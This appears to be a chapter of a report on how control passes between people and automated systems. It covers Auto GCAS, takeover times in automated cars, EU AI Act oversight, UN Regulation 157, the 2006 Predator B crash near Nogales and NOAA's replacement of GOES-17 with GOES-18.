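Verification covers the simple controller only under the conditions its engineers assumed. If the drone's position is wrong, the monitor calculates the wrong distance to the bridge. If a motor has failed, the drone may not be able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the boundary is then too close to the bridge.

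### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works in a similar way, except that it normally takes over from a pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it saved a student who had lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G (eight times the force of gravity). The student's F-16 was diving towards the ground, and the student was less than four seconds from death. The instructor, watching from another jet, could only shout over the radio.

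Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and starts a 5-G climb. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked its requirements. The system must first do no harm, for instance by never manoeuvring beyond the limits of the aircraft or pilot. It must then avoid interfering with low flying, combat or close formation, and only third prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the system runs on every flight, and very few flights are about to end in a crash. Even a small rate of needless climbs could cause more trouble than the system prevents, and could lead pilots to reject it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended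 partly on whether the system avoided needless climbs and manoeuvred as they would have.

In testing up to 2010, the Air Force's ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.2%, provided the tests were independent and resembled real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That count leaves out any cases where the system should have acted and didn't, but accident data also support the case for using it. Pete Mapes, a pilot physician, reviewed the Air Force's data and found that most deaths in its fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated.

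Pilots still wanted to be able to overrule the system. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team at first let pilots override it at all times, but extensive testing and talks with other test pilots changed the team's view. Defence Blog reports that the version in service on the F-16 does have an override.

### Who should have final authority

Many pilots and researchers hold that a person should always have final authority. *Enabling New Airspace Features for a More Complex and Growing NAS* (2025), from the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, calls for "maintaining the pilot's role as the ultimate authority" as air traffic technology advances. Inagaki acknowledges a practical argument for this view. Computers fail, and if one can act on its own authority, operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work.

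Inagaki nevertheless thinks it unwise to assume that this should always hold, and cites the engineer William Rouse. Rouse argued in 1988 that people need help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least time to ask for it. Anyone with enough time to instruct and supervise an automatic aid could probably do the task without it.

There are intermediate positions between leaving a machine in control and taking over. On a ten-level scale Inagaki uses, a computer at level 5 acts only if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Inagaki treats level 5 as the highest at which the person keeps final authority, and puts Auto GCAS at level 6.

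Inagaki's mathematical analysis of aborted take-offs suggests that the best choice can change within seconds. If an engine fails below V1, a decision speed set before each take-off, the pilot should stop. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to stop. At 150 knots, a jet covers about 77 metres of runway each second.

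Inagaki assumed that the engine sensor can give false alerts, that the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and that the loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Comparing the expected losses gave a different answer for each part of the take-off run.

| Aircraft's speed | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Between the two | It depends on the situation |
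| Almost at V1, where the pilot may hesitate over whether the alert is real | The computer |

An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so pilots have to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In a later experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between person and computer.

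The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and it covers only one kind of emergency. Of the 97 aborted take-offs that ended badly in the review AIN reported, only about 20 involved an engine failure. A computer with authority only over engine alerts would have played no part in most of the others, where the cause might have been harder for a sensor to identify.

Laboratory experiments on who should turn the automation on have had mixed results. In one experiment that Inagaki describes, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to use automation. In another, leaving the choice to people worked less well if their workload could rise suddenly, and in a third, tired participants often failed to turn the automation on when they should have. In a simulated nuclear plant emergency, level 6 automation completed the procedure fastest, but level 7 put the least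 mental load on the operators.

The most dangerous arrangement may be one in which the operator and the machine both keep some control. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, in Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot corrected for the push more and more strongly, as it would for a disturbance, while the pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed, although either the pilot or the autopilot could probably have flown it safely alone.

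An unconscious pilot cannot use final authority, so insisting that the pilot keep it protects nobody. But the strongest argument for letting a machine act without permission applies only in the fairly narrow set of cases where the machine can measure the hazard (the distance to the ground, for example), the right response is simple, and a person has too little time to decide. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) meets those conditions. An AI agent working on a business plan meets hardly any of them, and a person can usually pause the agent and think.

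### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

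As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

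For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

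Article 14 will not apply directly to many of the machines that operators supervise. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended law, lists the few articles of the Act that apply to products under certain other EU laws, including those on vehicles and aviation. Article 14 is not among them, but aviation regulators must take its requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into this group, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

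Article 14 gives the overseer the means to intervene but sets no threshold for intervention, so the provider and the organisation using the system must weigh the trade-offs. Its provision on automation bias may achieve little by itself, since many of the test-track drivers crashed despite warnings about the car's limits. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter as warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

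The wording on stopping requires the system to halt in a safe state, so a button that only cut the power would not be enough for a robot that was supporting a person's weight.

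## Handing over control while the system is running

Once someone decides that a person should take over, control has to pass to that person while the car, ship or aircraft keeps moving. The transfer takes time and can go wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. Unlike those experiments, the 2006 crash of a border patrol drone shows how moving control between two consoles can cause a worse fault than the one that prompted the move.

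### What a driver does after a takeover request

At Level 3, a driver can watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. The takeover then has roughly six stages, which overlap in practice.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The car gives a signal that the driver can see, hear or feel. | The signal comes too late, as some of Tesla's visibility alerts did, or the driver takes it for a false alarm. |
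| Attention | The driver drops the other task and looks at the road. | The driver is holding a phone and has to put it down first. |
| Understanding | The driver works out where the other vehicles are and why the car needs help. | The driver sees the lane ahead but misses the hazard. |
| Decision | The driver chooses to brake, steer or simply carry on. | The driver swerves when braking would have been enough. |
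| Action | The driver moves the controls. | A hurried driver brakes or steers too hard. |
| Stabilisation | The car settles at a safe speed and distance. | The gap to the car in front keeps shrinking. |

Researchers measure takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving, but they disagree about what counts as the start. Some use the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel. In their systematic review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the driver's first conscious input. This usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

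A hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver understands the situation. In two studies in the review, drivers took about the same time to get physically ready whatever the situation, perhaps because this part of the response is a reflex. The time to the first conscious input does vary. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because they had more to work out.

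An operator can consciously take control before understanding the situation. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given seven seconds' warning took over in 2.89 seconds on average but still had low situation awareness.

### Why averages mislead designers

Liang and colleagues quote an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. This figure comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who collected the average times from 520 experimental conditions in 129 studies. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

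The studies' results vary less than the range suggests. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) re-examined the same data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that only one condition averaged more than 8.7 seconds. The 2.72-second figure also combines different measurements. Pressing a button, braking and steering all count as taking over, and some studies started timing from an event on the road instead of a request.

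Reports from real cars give a lower figure. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers may have been professionals who were already watching the road, in which case the figure is weak evidence of how quickly somebody watching a film would respond.

For a designer, the main problem with these averages is that they hide the few drivers who take far longer to respond, because most respond fairly quickly. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

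For example, a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33 metres a second, when its driver gets a takeover request seven seconds before the car would reach a stationary lorry, a warning time common in experiments. The lorry is 233 metres away. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop the car in 93 metres, so the driver has about 4.2 seconds to start braking.

Designers can't tell from the average takeover time alone whether a seven-second warning is long enough. In Körber's heavy-traffic condition, the average driver took 3.52 seconds to take over and would stop with 23 metres to spare. Times had a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, however. If they follow a lognormal curve, a standard choice for times with a few very slow values, about 23% of drivers would start braking too late to stop. One in 20 would take 5.7 seconds or longer and would hit the lorry at 88 km/h or more unless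 they steered around it.

Some of the variation in drivers' response times is predictable. Ayoub and colleagues' summary of earlier research suggests that drivers take longer to respond when they are holding a device or looking away from the road, and when the alert is only visual. They respond faster with practice and when alerts combine sight, sound or vibration. The evidence on age is inconsistent.

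Drivers also take longer to resume control when they get more warning, by about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second, so most of the added time is still left when they take over.

### How much warning to give

The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the car would reach the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

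time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input for the driver to steer or brake and for the car to settle. Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds, so the buffer makes up most of the budget.

The 6-second average is a weak basis for a design because it depends partly on which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies listed in the review, they recommended the longest budget they had tried, or a longer one.

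If the time budget is very long, a driver may get the request well before the reason for it is visible, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. One study tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, while in another, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable budget also depends on speed. A third study judged seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

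Liang and colleagues suggest adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long a particular driver will need to take over in the current traffic and adds a buffer. Sensors on the wheel and pedals already help with this prediction, but methods that track the driver's gaze or mental state are less mature. The car must also recognise the problem early enough. If it detects a lorry only 100 metres away, it can give the driver only three seconds, even if the driver needs longer.

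### After the driver takes over

A takeover is still dangerous after the driver's first input. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had Level 2 systems, so the drivers were already supposed to be watching, and many took over without being asked. The researchers focused on 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car, and left out those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

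Wang and Zhou measured safety by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle in front when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of those, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. They estimate that about a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

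The 78.5% of drivers did not necessarily respond badly, because time to collision can fall even when a driver brakes hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the other car holds its speed, the gap stops shrinking after 5 seconds, with 5 metres left. But the time to collision falls to 2.6 seconds after one second of braking and 2.25 after three. It rises only when the braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is initially 3.3 metres per second squared.

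Drivers also tend to take over because a conflict is developing, and the study does not compare them with people who had been driving by hand in the same situations. It is still good evidence that a car's safety systems should not treat disengagement as the end of the emergency.

In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. A log that records only when the automation disengaged can therefore be slightly misleading about when the driver started to act.

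### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed international rules on this kind of handover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane without further input from the driver. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. The original version limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

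The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, stopping as safely as it can.

| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Start of the transition demand | Warn the driver, keep driving, and suspend films and other activities on its screens. |
| Within 4 seconds | Escalate the warning. |
| No earlier than 10 seconds | Start the minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over. |
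| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights and slow down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay put until a person drives away. The driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start. |

An unresponsive driver has at least ten seconds after the demand to take over before the car starts to stop itself, but the hazard may be less than ten seconds away. For a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in ten seconds and needs another 139 to stop, braking at 4 metres per second squared, so the demand must come at least 472 metres before the exit unless the car slows down sooner.

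For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue the takeover demand as soon as it detects the problem. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

The car also has to check, before any handover, that somebody is there to respond. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, then issues a transition demand after no more than 15 seconds of warning.

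During a transition demand, a driver can switch the system off by holding the wheel, provided the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver can instead override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. After the system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling its speed. This rule presumably prevents a driver from mistakenly leaving the driving to a less capable system. Emergency braking must stay available after the handover, which fits what Wang and Zhou found about the seconds after disengagement.

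These rules are stricter than a simple test for hands on the wheel, but drivers can pay attention without understanding the situation. The test-track drivers who hit an object were looking at it. The fallback manoeuvre can also put the car's occupants and the drivers behind them at risk on a fast motorway, because a car that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre stops in its own lane.

### The new UN rules

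On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted broader rules that cover fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One of the two new instruments, UN Regulation 185, applies to buses and lorries as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary of the drafts, explains that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a fixed set of tests. The system must manage transitions between automatic and manual control and have a safe fallback. Manufacturers will therefore have to defend their own choices about how to hand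 over control, and the quality of the result will depend heavily on how well the authorities examine the argument.

Draft guidance for the new rules separates features that rely on a person as a fallback from those that do not. SAE, a standards body, proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) to clarify that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the conditions they can handle. A manufacturer could not then excuse a poor automatic stop by pointing out that someone was in the driver's seat. The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating the demands on people who must supervise these systems.

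### Time budgets at sea

People usually have minutes to take control of a ship, compared with seconds for a car. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, likens a person taking over from an autonomous ship to a captain called to the bridge by a junior officer. The ship has been running without the captain, who arrives knowing little about the problem and has to understand it quickly.

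In a survey of 47 qualified captains, respondents thought they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. Some also described the most stressful call of their careers. It took them 3.1 minutes on average to get ready, and they had 8.1 minutes available.

The averages again do not show the slow cases. The longest emergency time reported was 10 minutes, and nine captains reported 5 minutes. A ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles in 5 minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

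The captains' opinion of the information they received matters as much as the times. In the 37 most stressful cases, they rated the junior officer's handover as effective in 27 and ineffective in one. They rated the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment as effective in 18 and ineffective in 11. An officer can answer questions and mention something odd that no alarm covers. Someone taking over from an autonomous ship would have only the equipment, at least at first.

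The figures are rough. The sample was small, the captains were relying on memory, and their times included walking to the bridge, which an operator on shore would not have to do. An operator on shore may also lack the view out of the window and the feel of the ship's motion that a captain has on the bridge.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the southern US border for Customs and Border Protection. A pilot employed by the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from one of two almost identical consoles in a ground station, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Either console could fly the aircraft, so the agent's console was also the backup for the pilot's.

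The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains how the same lever did different jobs on the two consoles.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

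During the flight the pilot's console locked up, and the pilot switched control to the camera operator's console, where the lever was normally in the middle. The checklist required first moving that lever forward to match the one on the frozen console, but the pilot did not consult the checklist or match the levers. When the camera operator's console took control, the position of its lever shut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

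The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need it. Another screen showed faults, but it mixed them with many other warnings in no order of priority, and every fault set off the same tone. The pilot could not easily tell whether the second console had frozen as well.

According to *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, the pilot then turned off the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to climb on a preset route. Without engine power it could only glide, and it soon dropped too low for a direct radio link. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick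 diagnosis.

The aircraft also had an automatic ignition system, but Carrigan and colleagues found that it worked only with a satellite link. When the engine stopped, the aircraft shut down that link to save its battery, so the ignition system could not restart the engine.

### Pilot error or bad design

The NTSB gave the probable causes as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B, and was allowed to fly it only with an instructor in the control station. The instructor was in another building. Carrigan and colleagues report that the instructor, on arriving, saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but attempts to regain contact failed.

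The procedure called for an avionics technician to take the camera operator's seat and help with the checklist. A technician was in the room, but the pilot moved to the second console without that help.

There is a strong case for blaming the design as well. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard had also stopped after its crew switched positions, though that crew restarted it. Because two crews made the same mistake on nearly the same equipment, better discipline alone is unlikely to prevent it. Carrigan and colleagues argue for a warning and a lockout that would prevent the transfer while the controls are set differently.

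An interlock proposed after the crash would block a transfer of control if the levers did not match. In October 2007 the NTSB still could not judge whether it worked, because Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the details.

An interlock needs careful design because the pilot needs to transfer control when a console freezes. If the software could no longer read the frozen console's levers, a strict interlock might block the transfer and leave the aircraft with no working controls. The interlock could instead compare the second console's levers with the last commands the aircraft received. Alternatively, the aircraft could keep its last fuel setting until the new pilot deliberately moves the lever.

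A logbook showed nine lockups of the first console in the three months before the crash, including two before take-off on the day of the crash. Carrigan and colleagues count 16 over five months. Staff treated the lockups as routine and restarted the equipment without finding the cause. After the last lockup before the flight, they swapped the main processor boards of the two consoles. The NTSB criticised the swap because it could move the fault to the backup console.

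Each earlier lockup that ended harmlessly may have made the next one seem less serious. But every lockup in flight could force a transfer, and each transfer gave the crew another chance to leave the lever in the wrong place. If a crew made that mistake once in 50 transfers (an invented figure), the chance of at least one stopped engine in 16 transfers would be 28%. In November 2006, seven months after the crash, another of the agency's Predator Bs had a console lockup in flight. The pilot brought the aircraft back, but a camera fault altered the view during the landing, and the pilot steered off the runway.

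### When the link is lost

When an unmanned aircraft can no longer receive commands, it follows a lost-link procedure. This hands control from the pilot to the aircraft, and the pilot has to prepare it in advance. The Predator B flew a loop of preset positions and altitudes until somebody restored the link. It could not land by itself, so if the link stayed down, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the loop.

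The NTSB found that route designers had no standard method for keeping these routes away from towns and other places where a crash could do harm. The procedure was also complicated, and pilots did not know which way the aircraft would first fly. They had to raise the preset altitude as the aircraft moved away from the airfield, but one pilot set the altitude at the start and never changed it. A higher setting would have improved the chance of recovering the direct link.

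Air traffic controllers also needed to know the plan, but Customs and Border Protection had changed some of the routes without telling them. On the night of the crash, the loss of engine power also shut off the transponder, the device that reports the aircraft's identity and altitude to controllers. Controllers contacted the pilot, who did not mention that the aircraft had dropped below its reserved airspace. Nobody declared an emergency, so other pilots got no warning about the aircraft gliding without power.

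The NTSB recommended routes that would minimize the risk to people on the ground and lead the aircraft to a safe place to crash if the link never returned. It also wanted pilots to learn what the aircraft would do, and it wanted a way to restart the engine without a direct link. A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. The aircraft entered its preset route because its engine had stopped, but the route assumed a working engine.

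### What a handover must convey and confirm

The drivers and the Nogales pilot needed the same five things. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that human intervention gives limited protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene.

| What the new controller needs | For a driver on a motorway | What went wrong at Nogales | A way to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
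| The machine's state | Speed, lane and nearby traffic | The levers did not match, and the main display showed no engine data. | Software compares the controls before the transfer. |
| The fault | Why the car cannot continue | Nothing showed what had frozen or how far the problem went. | The new controller repeats the fault and what still works. |
| The time left | Seconds to the hazard or to the automatic stop | The pilot had no clear sign that the engine had stopped, or of how soon the link would fail. | A countdown, or a time that both people agree on. |
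| Who has control | Whether the car is still steering | The pilot could not tell whether the second console was working. | Both sides show the same answer, and a small test input gets a response. |
| Acceptance | Hands on the wheel and attention on the road | The switch went through before the second console was ready. | The old controller keeps control until the new one accepts. |

The person taking over should accept control as the last step of the handover, after learning the machine's state. Someone who accepts earlier has agreed to be responsible for the machine without knowing what state it is in. Until the new operator accepts, the person or machine already in control should keep it if possible. Regulation 157 works this way in ordinary cases. The car keeps driving while it asks the driver to take over (the "transition demand"), and it stops itself if the driver never accepts.

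At Nogales the first console could not keep control because it had frozen. A handover from a failed console needs some other safe holding state. An aircraft, for example, might keep its engine running and fly level while the crew sorts out the consoles. The crew should also be able to undo the transfer. Carrigan and colleagues note that the checklist required both operators to stay in their seats in case control had to go back, but the camera operator left the control station.

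Operators have to keep checking the system after the transfer. A pilot who checked the engine, altitude and controls a few seconds after switching would have had a good chance of noticing the stopped engine while the direct link still worked, provided the console showed the engine data. Drivers need a similar check. Wang and Zhou found that the gap to the car in front often kept shrinking after the driver took over.

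The time available limits how much a person can absorb. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, ten seconds allows 25 words, and listening to them takes some of a driver's attention off the road. A car can realistically convey little more than the need to take over and perhaps the direction of the hazard, whereas a captain with eight minutes has time for a proper briefing and some questions.

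In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army pilots on simultaneous tasks, some of which automation could take over. When displays explained what the automation was doing and why, the pilots had a higher workload and understood the situation less well. They also understood the situation better when they chose to hand over a task than when the automation took it without their consent.

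Those pilots were giving tasks to a machine, so the results may not apply to someone taking back control in an emergency. Still, the results suggest that a display should show the few facts the person needs at that moment and leave the rest available on request. Such a display would have suited the Nogales pilot, who had a screen full of warnings but needed to see only that the engine had stopped and the fuel valve was closed.

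A written checklist works when people have a minute or two and someone to read it with. In a shorter handover, or when an operator is alone and under pressure, software has to do most of the checking. It can compare two levers in a fraction of a second, whether or not anyone opens the checklist.

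## Transferring duties to a replacement system

When operators replace a machine, its duties pass to the new one permanently, whereas a driver who takes over from a car usually gives control back later. Operators also often have months or years to plan the change. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US government's weather satellites, has published most of the steps it took to replace a faulty satellite, GOES-17, with a new one, GOES-18.

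These satellites scan the Earth on programmed schedules, and onboard software makes some routine adjustments, but ground controllers decide where each satellite goes and what work it does. Forecasters use the images day and night, so NOAA had to transfer the work without a long gap.

### The cooling fault on GOES-17

The main camera on the GOES-17 satellite records 16 channels (bands of visible and infrared light), and its infrared detectors have to stay extremely cold. Pipes filled with propylene were meant to carry heat to a radiator facing space, but soon after the launch in March 2018, controllers found that almost no heat was reaching the radiator. Van Naarden and Lindsey, an engineer and a scientist who worked on the satellite, wrote in a 2019 article that the cooling system had only about 5% of its capacity. At first, 13 of the 16 channels could not produce images around midnight at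 the satellite's position, when the sun shone straight into the camera.

The team recovered most of the lost images. They rotated the satellite by 180 degrees twice a year to keep sunlight out, ran the spare cooler alongside the main one, let the detectors run warmer than planned and changed the detectors' settings every night. They expected to get 97% of the intended data over a year. SpaceNews reported that the workarounds also shortened the satellite's life.

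The 97% average understates the fault's effect on forecasters, because the missing images came from a few hours of the night at certain times of year. One of these warm periods fell at the height of hurricane season. But the sun's angle is predictable, so NOAA could forecast months ahead how hot GOES-17's detectors would get, which channels would be affected, and when.

In June 2021 NOAA announced that it would put its next satellite, the future GOES-18, into service as soon as possible after launch. Engineers had redesigned the satellite's cooling system.

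### Moving the images first

GOES-18 reached orbit in March 2022. According to NOAA's *GOES-18 Post-Launch Testing and Transition to Operations*, controllers did the first part of its testing at a separate test position, then moved the satellite close to GOES-17 for the rest so that it could supply images during that year's warm periods. The main dates come from that page and NOAA's *GOES-18 Operational Readiness Timeline*.

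| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2022 | GOES-18's images replaced GOES-17's for four hours as a test. Some users reported better pictures. |
| 28 July | NOAA rated the basic images "provisional", meaning fit for operational use. |
| 1 August to 8 September | Users received GOES-18's images together with GOES-17's lightning and space-weather data. |
| 8 September to 13 October | GOES-17 supplied the images again while tests of GOES-18 continued. |
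| 13 October to 16 November | GOES-18 supplied the images for a second warm period. |
| 4 January 2023 | GOES-18 took over all the duties. |

NOAA calls this mix of images from different satellites "interleaving." Users saw a single stream, but each image was labeled with the satellite that took it, so anyone who found a fault could trace it to that satellite.

NOAA's *GOES Constellation with West Transition Plan* (2022) shows that GOES-17 still supplied the products calculated from the images, such as cloud maps, during these periods. NOAA checked GOES-18's versions one by one. In late September it approved the map of where clouds were, but held back other cloud and wind products because of discrepancies in the product that separates water clouds from ice clouds. It approved that product on 1 December.

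### The new satellite's own fault

In early June 2022, NOAA found faint vertical stripes, like a barcode, in one of GOES-18's infrared channels. The channel was also noisier than it had been on the two previous satellites. Engineers were certain that the cooling system was not responsible, but did not know the cause. NOAA's *January News* (2023) described the stripes as undiagnosed and unresolved two weeks after the switch, and engineers were still looking for the cause in March.

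NOAA judged that the faint stripes in one of the replacement satellite's channels did not stop forecasters from detecting weather features and would have little effect on their work. The National Weather Service had also asked NOAA to speed up the switch. Waiting for a flawless replacement would have left forecasters with the worse satellite, GOES-17, which predictably lost several channels on some nights. Because the cause of the stripes was unknown, they could still have become worse, but by January NOAA had watched them for seven months and still had GOES-17 to fall back on.

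GOES-18 replaced GOES-17 as the GOES-West weather satellite at 1800 UTC on 4 January 2023. NOAA's *GOES-18 Operational Declaration as GOES-West* (2023) states that GOES-17's main broadcast ended then, but that some services would carry data from both satellites until GOES-17 left its position a few days later. GOES-17 then moved to a storage position from which it could stand in for either of the two working satellites. Some checks of GOES-18 were unfinished when it took over, including one on a product that tracks moving ice.

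### A procedure for replacement

Operators of other machines can use much the same sequence.

| Stage | What the operator has to settle | What NOAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | What the new system must do, and which defects are tolerable | Validated each product separately, in stages |
| Parallel running | How to compare the two systems on the same work | Ran both cameras from almost the same position |
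| Partial transfer | Which duties can move first, and when | Moved the basic images during the warm periods |
| Switch | The exact time, and who does what from then on | Ended one main broadcast and began the other on 4 January |
| Rollback | What would trigger a return to the old system, and how long it would take | Went back to GOES-17's images twice, as planned |
| Standby | How long the old system stays ready, and for which duties | Stored GOES-17 as a spare |

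It helps to write the acceptance criteria before the tests begin, because a team that has worked for months and has a failing machine to replace can talk itself into tolerating serious defects.

NOAA's planned returns to GOES-17 also served as rehearsals for a rollback. Before the November return, NOAA warned users to expect about 20 minutes without GOES-17's data (*GOES-West Operational Interleave of GOES-17 and GOES-18 Ends November 16th, 2022*, 2022). An operator who has never switched back to the old system can only guess how long such a gap will last, possibly during an emergency.

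Rollback tends to get harder with time. The new program may store records in a form that the old one cannot read, or the staff who knew the old system may leave. A standby must also perform well at the duty it might have to resume. GOES-17 could replace a failed satellite for most of the year, but it would be a poor substitute on nights in hurricane season when it overheats.

### What parallel running cannot show

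Parallel running suited the GOES cameras because photographing a storm does not change it. Both satellites could watch the same storm from almost the same angle, so NOAA could compare the pictures directly.

A machine that acts on its surroundings is harder to compare with its replacement. Suppose a new steering program would let a car drift sideways by 10 centimetres a second. In a silent test, the old program steers and keeps the car centred, while the new one only proposes steering angles, each almost right. If the new program were in control, the car would be a metre off centre after ten seconds. The silent test would never include that situation, so it couldn't show whether the new program could recover.

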